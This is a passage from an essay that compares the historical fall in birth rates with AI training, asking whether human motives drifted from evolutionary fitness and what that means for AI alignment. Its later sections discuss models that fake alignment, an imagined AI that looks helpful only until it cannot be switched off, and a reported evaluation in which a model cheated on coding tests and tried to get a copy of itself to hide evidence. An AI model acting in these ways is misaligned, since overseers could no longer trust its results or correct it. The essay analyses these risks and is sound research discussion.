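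The reversal came at different times in different societies. Skirbekk, in *Fertility trends by social status*, compared societies over several centuries and found that as fertility fell in each one, people with high incomes or good occupations went from having more children than others to having fewer, or the same number. That would put the reversal no earlier than the late eighteenth century in France, and in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century in most of Europe. Education is an exception, since more educated people have had fewer children since early in the twentieth century, which is as far back as researchers have been able to check.

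In England, rich couples stopped having more children than poor ones a century before couples began to limit their families, so contraception can't have been the reason. Wealthy couples who married before 1780 had clearly more births than poor ones, but Clark and colleagues found that rich and poor couples who married between 1780 and 1879 had families of the same size.

The rich also lost less fitness than their lower birth rates suggest, because their children were usually more likely to survive. If 95% of rich children and 80% of poor children grew up, a rich family with 30% fewer births than a poor one would have only 17% fewer surviving children. This survival advantage disappeared as child deaths became rare everywhere.

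Families may have become smaller partly because people wanted fewer children. Colleran (2015) studied a population moving from subsistence farming into a market economy and attributed the new pattern to changing preferences about family size, not to educated people starting families later.

### Fewer children, richer descendants

Small families could still have served reproductive fitness if the children were richer as a result and then had large families themselves. Robin Hanson suggests this happened among some of our ancestors.

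In a 2012 study, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether having fewer children could lead to more descendants in the long run. They followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 for up to four generations. The descendants of people with few children did better at school, stayed in education longer and earned more, especially in families that were already well off. But these richer descendants did not have enough extra children to make up for the small families they came from. According to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, small families reduced the number of long-term descendants.

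Some couples in the study may have had few children because they had trouble conceiving, and their descendants would also have had small families if they inherited the problem. Conditions in Sweden were also unusually good that century. There was no famine, and wealth might matter more to survival during one. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the loss was about to reverse.

Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, treat the Swedish result as evidence that limiting births was bad for fitness. They complain that evolutionary psychologists often assume modern behaviour is a mismatch without counting how many children people have. The Swedish study is one of the few that did so over several generations.

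The couples may have been doing what they wanted. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that small families can be clearly explained as a way of giving each child a better start only from the demographic transition onwards. If that was the Swedish parents' aim, they succeeded. They had to choose between more descendants and more successful ones, and many chose the more successful ones, as people who would fail the aim test might be expected to do.

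### Devices, deaths, schools or ideas

New contraceptives can't explain the start of the decline, because French couples were already having fewer children without them, but they matter more for the later decline. In the example of the woman with three children at 31, the pill prevents one more birth than withdrawal does, and it doesn't depend on her husband's self-control. It could reduce a family of four or five children to three, but most of the reduction in family size was possible without it.

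Lower child mortality doesn't explain why births fell in France. Parents who expect to lose fewer children need fewer births, but the share of French village children who reached fourteen hardly changed. Blanc estimates that about half of French children died before the age of five, far more than the village records show, but he too dates the improvement to the middle of the nineteenth century, long after births began to fall.

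In England, better survival could account for more of the fall in births, but at most about two-thirds. Even if couples before 1880 had been aiming for the 3.9 surviving children they had, couples in 1900–1949 would have needed 4.3 births to reach the same number, and they had 3.4. The twin evidence makes even two-thirds doubtful, because it suggests that the earlier couples were not aiming for any particular number.

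The rewards of schooling also came too late to explain why families first shrank in France. In England they seem to have had no effect on family size for some time. In the families that Clark and colleagues traced, nearly a third of the children born between 1840 and 1860 were at school or in training at 14 to 16. This cost their parents money, but there was no sign that the parents limited births to pay for it. An extra sibling did very little harm to a child's prospects. By the time of the Swedish study, small families did bring more education and income, so schooling better explains why families stayed small than why they first shrank.

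New ideas about what was permissible within marriage fit the French case best and also help explain how the change spread. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2019) found that societies linguistically and culturally closer to France faced lower barriers to adopting birth control. In England, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant went on trial in 1877 for publishing a pamphlet on contraception, and the publicity spread the pamphlet's message. Blanc cites evidence that fertility norms in England and other English-speaking countries changed after the trial.

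Ideas alone were not enough, though. Where the Church was weak, fertility fell most in densely populated places, and Blanc takes this to mean that people there had already wanted smaller families. In UCLA Anderson Review, Wacziarg likewise suggests that economic motives become dominant once the social penalties for contraception disappear. He speculates that anticlericalism and erotic novels helped remove those penalties in France.

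If this is right, French couples may not have acquired any new desire around 1760. They already wanted sex, comfort and a family they could afford, but fear of sin had kept them from having all three. Their desires would then have matched their fitness only while a religious rule kept them from using an easy method of avoiding pregnancy. Such a rule links desire to fitness much less securely than biology links sex to pregnancy, because it can fail as soon as people stop believing in it.

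### Whether the environment had changed

The idea that motives fail to serve reproductive fitness only when the environment changes radically could still be right if the weakening of the Church counts as such a change. Whether it does depends on how we define the environment.

On a narrow definition, the environment consists of physical conditions such as food, disease, tools and medicine. A French villager in 1780 ate much the same food as his grandfather, lost about as many children and had no new contraceptives. On this definition, couples began to leave fewer descendants before their environment changed radically. That change came later, when child mortality fell and modern contraceptives became available.

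Symons's wider definition requires only one changed feature. The pill clearly qualifies, and so does low child mortality, since nothing like 91% survival to age fourteen had been normal before. Tolerance of small families is harder to classify. The Tapirapé and the Ache both approved of limiting births, so such tolerance probably existed long before 1760. An organised Church that forbade couples to limit births may be newer than the tolerance.

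Tooby and Cosmides define the environment more broadly still, including whatever conditions affected a particular trait. For decisions about children, these include what neighbours do, what relatives expect and what success seems to require. By that standard, much had changed for a Parisian shopkeeper in 1780, but also for Roman senators and Venetian nobles.

Counting beliefs and customs as part of the environment risks making the claim impossible to test. Whenever people start having fewer children, somebody can find a new belief or custom that appeared around the same time and call it the change in environment. A test would require listing beforehand which ideas lie outside the ancestral range, which nobody has done, and then checking whether families shrank where those ideas spread and nowhere else.

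Yudkowsky mentions culture and self-reflection alongside technology, so his account allows ideas some role. The French decline in family size fits that part of his account fairly well. It fits the "very fast burst" less well, because two centuries, or about eight generations, passed between the first smaller families in France and the contraceptive pill.

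## What the human record implies for AI training

Both sides of the AI debate can find support in the French case, because two centuries is slow for a technological shock but fast for evolution. What the case implies for AI depends on what the argument from evolution is meant to prove, and people use that argument to support different conclusions.

### A weaker and a stronger argument

While defending his essay, Sotala came to think that people often treat two arguments as one. In the weaker argument, selection gave people a drive because of its past effects, and the drive persists after those effects change. Likewise, developers who train an AI to pursue a goal in one setting have no particular reason to expect it to pursue the same goal in a very different one. The argument does not establish how much the AI's behaviour will change.

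The stronger argument is that human behaviour has lost all connection with fitness, so an AI's behaviour will probably depart beyond recognition from what its developers intended. Sotala accepts the weaker argument but rejects this one, which he finds in a passage by Nate Soares. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* also quotes the passage. Soares writes that the good behaviour people praised in an early AI will "predictably fail to generalize with the capabilities", much as people invented condoms once they were intelligent enough.

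leogao thinks the weaker argument is enough. He imagines an AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles, but whose users can switch it off if it displeases them. Pleasing them is the best way to keep making squiggles, so the AI looks helpful to its developers. Once nobody can switch it off, it kills everyone and makes squiggles, though its drive has not changed.

He thinks the risk is greatest with drives that leave people to work out how to satisfy them. A blink is much the same in any century, but curiosity and the fear of death prescribe almost no particular action, so people can act on them in new ways as they learn more. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but very recently in evolutionary terms, people acting on very old motives eradicated smallpox.

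Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood those motives well and might have cheered the doctors. He thinks people would generally still be happy with the results if an AI's values carried over to new situations in the same way.

That is reassuring only if the AI has the right motive. A medical AI that cares about patients' health will do more good as it finds new ways to protect them. One that cares about patients' ratings may behave identically at first, but becoming more capable will help it raise them without curing anyone. Sotala's reply doesn't help a developer tell the two apart. So leogao is right that the weaker argument justifies concern, though it can't show that disaster is likely.

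Sotala and Leogao also disagree about whether training an AI towards a constant target gives it a more reliable aim. Sotala expects that it does. He points out that selection favoured different traits at different times, whereas developers always rewarded AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, for winning. Leogao suspects that even AlphaGo has no single goal of winning, only separate drives that suit different positions on the board. He admits that this is hard to settle without better ways to examine what happens inside such programs.

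The weaker argument requires only a drive that persisted after its effects changed, so it doesn't depend on when human motives stopped serving fitness. The desire for status is a good example, because people still want status even though high-status people went from having more children than others to having fewer. The date still matters because it affects how much developers can learn from the way AI systems behave now.

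### If motives served fitness until conditions changed

If the weak reading of the historical claim is right, people's motives served fitness until conditions changed greatly. Before that change, an observer could hardly have told a man who wanted sex from one who wanted descendants. A developer would have the same difficulty inferring a well-behaved model's goals from its behavior.

Yudkowsky relies on this in the list on MIRI's site, where he argues that developers can't let a dangerous system kill people and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He also expects some faults to stay hidden until a system is highly capable. One is that the system changes its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If that fault appears at a typical point, he reasons, about half of the others will first appear after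 it.

An invented example illustrates how little a passed test would then be worth. Suppose half of all new models have a goal that will cause harm under later conditions. Call these models unsound and the rest sound. Every sound model passes its developers' tests, and so does a share *q* of the unsound ones. The chance that a model is unsound even though it passed is

*q* / (1 + *q*)

If hardly anything in the tests brings out the bad goal, *q* might be 95%. The chance is then 49%, compared with 50% before the tests.

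The human record also gives some reason for optimism about AI training. People took the same wants into deserts, rainforests and farming villages, and men's status was linked to their reproduction about as strongly among farmers with ploughs as among foragers. An unfamiliar setting was therefore not enough to break the link. The pill separated sex from pregnancy by changing one condition that the connection between them depended on. If developers can work out what a model's good behaviour depends on, they can change that condition in a test and see whether the behaviour persists.

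Developers can also retrain a model far faster than selection can change a species. Yudkowsky replies that retraining won't help if the first serious failure kills everyone. Human history can't settle whether he is right, because falling birth rates have left people plenty of time to react.

### If motives carried a fitness cost from the start

Suppose that people's motives always left them with clearly fewer descendants than they could have had. If AI training resembles selection in this respect, models should already be departing from their targets in ordinary training and testing.

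If a gap between human motives and fitness existed from the beginning, an AI's bad goals should also show early, and a long clean record would be real evidence of safety. This would weaken the common pessimist argument that the real test hasn't come yet because current models, though mostly well behaved, are still too weak to do much harm. In the invented example, if only 20% of unsound models pass their tests, the chance that a model that passed is unsound falls to 17%.

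If, on the other hand, human motives reduced reproductive fitness even before modern technology, that would support the pessimists' claim that training a system on a target doesn't make that target its goal. Selection favoured whatever spread genes for as long as there had been people, yet they still cared about comfort, respect and revenge for their own sake. Modern technology could not fully explain the mismatch between their motives and fitness. Developers would then have to worry about a model's goals even in the conditions they trained it for, though they could study the problem while their systems were weak.

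A shortfall doesn't always come from a wrong goal. A woman who had seven births instead of ten may have been hungry, and a model with a low score may be bad at the task. A model that pursued something other than the task its developers had set would be better evidence of a wrong goal.

A small gap between an AI's motives and its training objective now would not predict the size of a later gap, just as the reproductive fitness foragers lost by following their motives would not predict how much people with clinics and contraceptives lose. Pessimists can therefore accept that divergence appears early and still expect it to get much worse.

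### A model that pursued the score

Some current models pursue a score instead of the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's new flagship model. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, published its evaluation of the model in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time.

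The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
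| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't measure the model's goals alone. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

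The result shows that a model can depart from what people want under test conditions, even when the world hasn't changed much. The second case predicts this, but the result fits less well with the idea that training doesn't install its target. A developer may want a working program, while the training may reward a program that passes an automatic check. If OpenAI trained the model this way, the model may have learned to pass checks by any means, which would match the reward quite closely. METR's post doesn't establish whether this happened.

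Most people do not pursue reproductive fitness the way a cheating model pursues a higher score. The nearest human equivalent to such a model might be a man who fathers hundreds of children through sperm banks. A couple who use contraception do the opposite, because they get what they want but have fewer children. Cheating by models is therefore good evidence that a score can be a poor substitute for what developers want, but weaker evidence that AI goals will drift away from the score as human goals drifted away from fitness.

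In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, a character called Simplicia objects that developers routinely train deep learning systems for very specific tasks. She thinks this contradicts the belief that training for something can't produce it. The cheating shows how carefully developers need to choose what to train for, but it doesn't refute her objection.

METR was partly reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

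But OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. So an early form of the deception Yudkowsky describes has already appeared in a model that METR doesn't think could fully automate AI research. This counts against the view that such faults will appear only in far more capable systems, although that might still be true of more serious ones.

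METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In the invented example, punishing every fault developers find might raise the share of unsound models that pass from 20% to 70%. The chance that a model that passed is unsound would then rise from 17% to 41%. Early faults are useful warnings, but removing the visible ones can leave developers in nearly the same position as if there had been no early faults.

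### Whether evolution resembles training

The two cases matter only if evolution is a reasonable model of AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it isn't. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* explains that Pope thinks human history supports no side of the debate, including his own.

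Pope argues that evolution shapes how brains learn rather than training them directly, and that each person then learns from scratch. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in twenty years, while selection acts once. Most of what a person learned used to be lost when they died. Once culture let people pass some of it on, human abilities grew enormously, but selection was far too slow to correct what people learned to want.

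To repeat this, Pope writes, a developer would have to do three things:

- build a learning system inside the AI whose own objective leaves out human values
- give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that made it
- let it run without supervision or correction.

He thinks no sensible developer would do this. One online commenter has speculated that models which reason at great length about hard problems nearly meet these conditions.

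Pope also regards people in ancestral and modern environments as separate training runs, rather than treating ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment, because each person learns in the environment they grow up in. This fits the French decline well. A woman born in Provence in 1750 grew up with different priests and neighbours from a woman born there in 1650, and may have learned different wants from them.

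But it doesn't fit every case. A woman who first took the pill in 1960, at thirty, had already formed most of her wants. She was more like a trained model in new conditions, except that she could keep learning.

Pope is right that developers can't use human history to predict how far or how fast an AI's behaviour will drift, because evolution and AI training differ too much. However, two goals that lead to the same behaviour are hard to tell apart, whether or not AI training is compared with human evolution.

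Pope would rather look for evidence in AI itself. He lists eight methods of aligning models and eleven recent advances in making them more capable, and expects that no advance would ruin any of the methods. Researchers could test this by choosing one advance and one method and checking whether the advance makes the method less effective. Such tests would be far better evidence about these advances than birth rates are, though they still couldn't show what happens in systems much more capable than today's.

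### Which human goals to count

Even if the comparison is fair, the result depends on which goals one counts. Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people still pursue status with great ingenuity, through careers their ancestors could not have imagined. Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed his claim. He now argues only that selection can give people an abstract goal as well as specific tastes, such as those for sugar or smooth skin, and he doesn't think this makes alignment easy.

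In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight took up Tyre's idea but warned against deciding what evolution was aiming for after seeing what people do. Modern people are keen to watch short videos on their phones, for example, but Dynomight thinks it would be silly to conclude that evolution had succeeded in making them do so. Dynomight therefore counts only lasting goals that were closely tied to reproduction in ancestral conditions, such as avoiding starvation.

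Dynomight picked seven such goals and scored how strongly people still pursue each, from 0 to 10. Status got 10, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average across all seven was 8.2. Dynomight says the scores are made up, so they only illustrate an opinion.

Even with a list of people's goals, Dynomight could draw two contradictory conclusions. One is that selection failed, because those goals no longer lead to many descendants and few men donate to sperm banks. The other is that selection did rather well, because people still go to great trouble to have children even though they have birth control.

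Which of these conclusions applies to AI depends on what developers want from training. The human desire for status survived great changes, which is mildly encouraging for developers who want a model to care about honesty itself, because it suggests that an abstract goal can last. But the effect of that desire on family size reversed, which is a warning for developers who want honesty only as a means to some further result.

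Dynomight also thinks culture is a large part of why people still have children, and doubts that an AI would have anything similar to keep it on course. The French case supports the point about culture, since many couples seem to have had large families partly because the Church condemned withdrawal. A model's good behaviour might likewise depend on monitoring or the threat of retraining. Developers could check for this by testing whether the model behaves differently when it has reason to believe nobody is watching.
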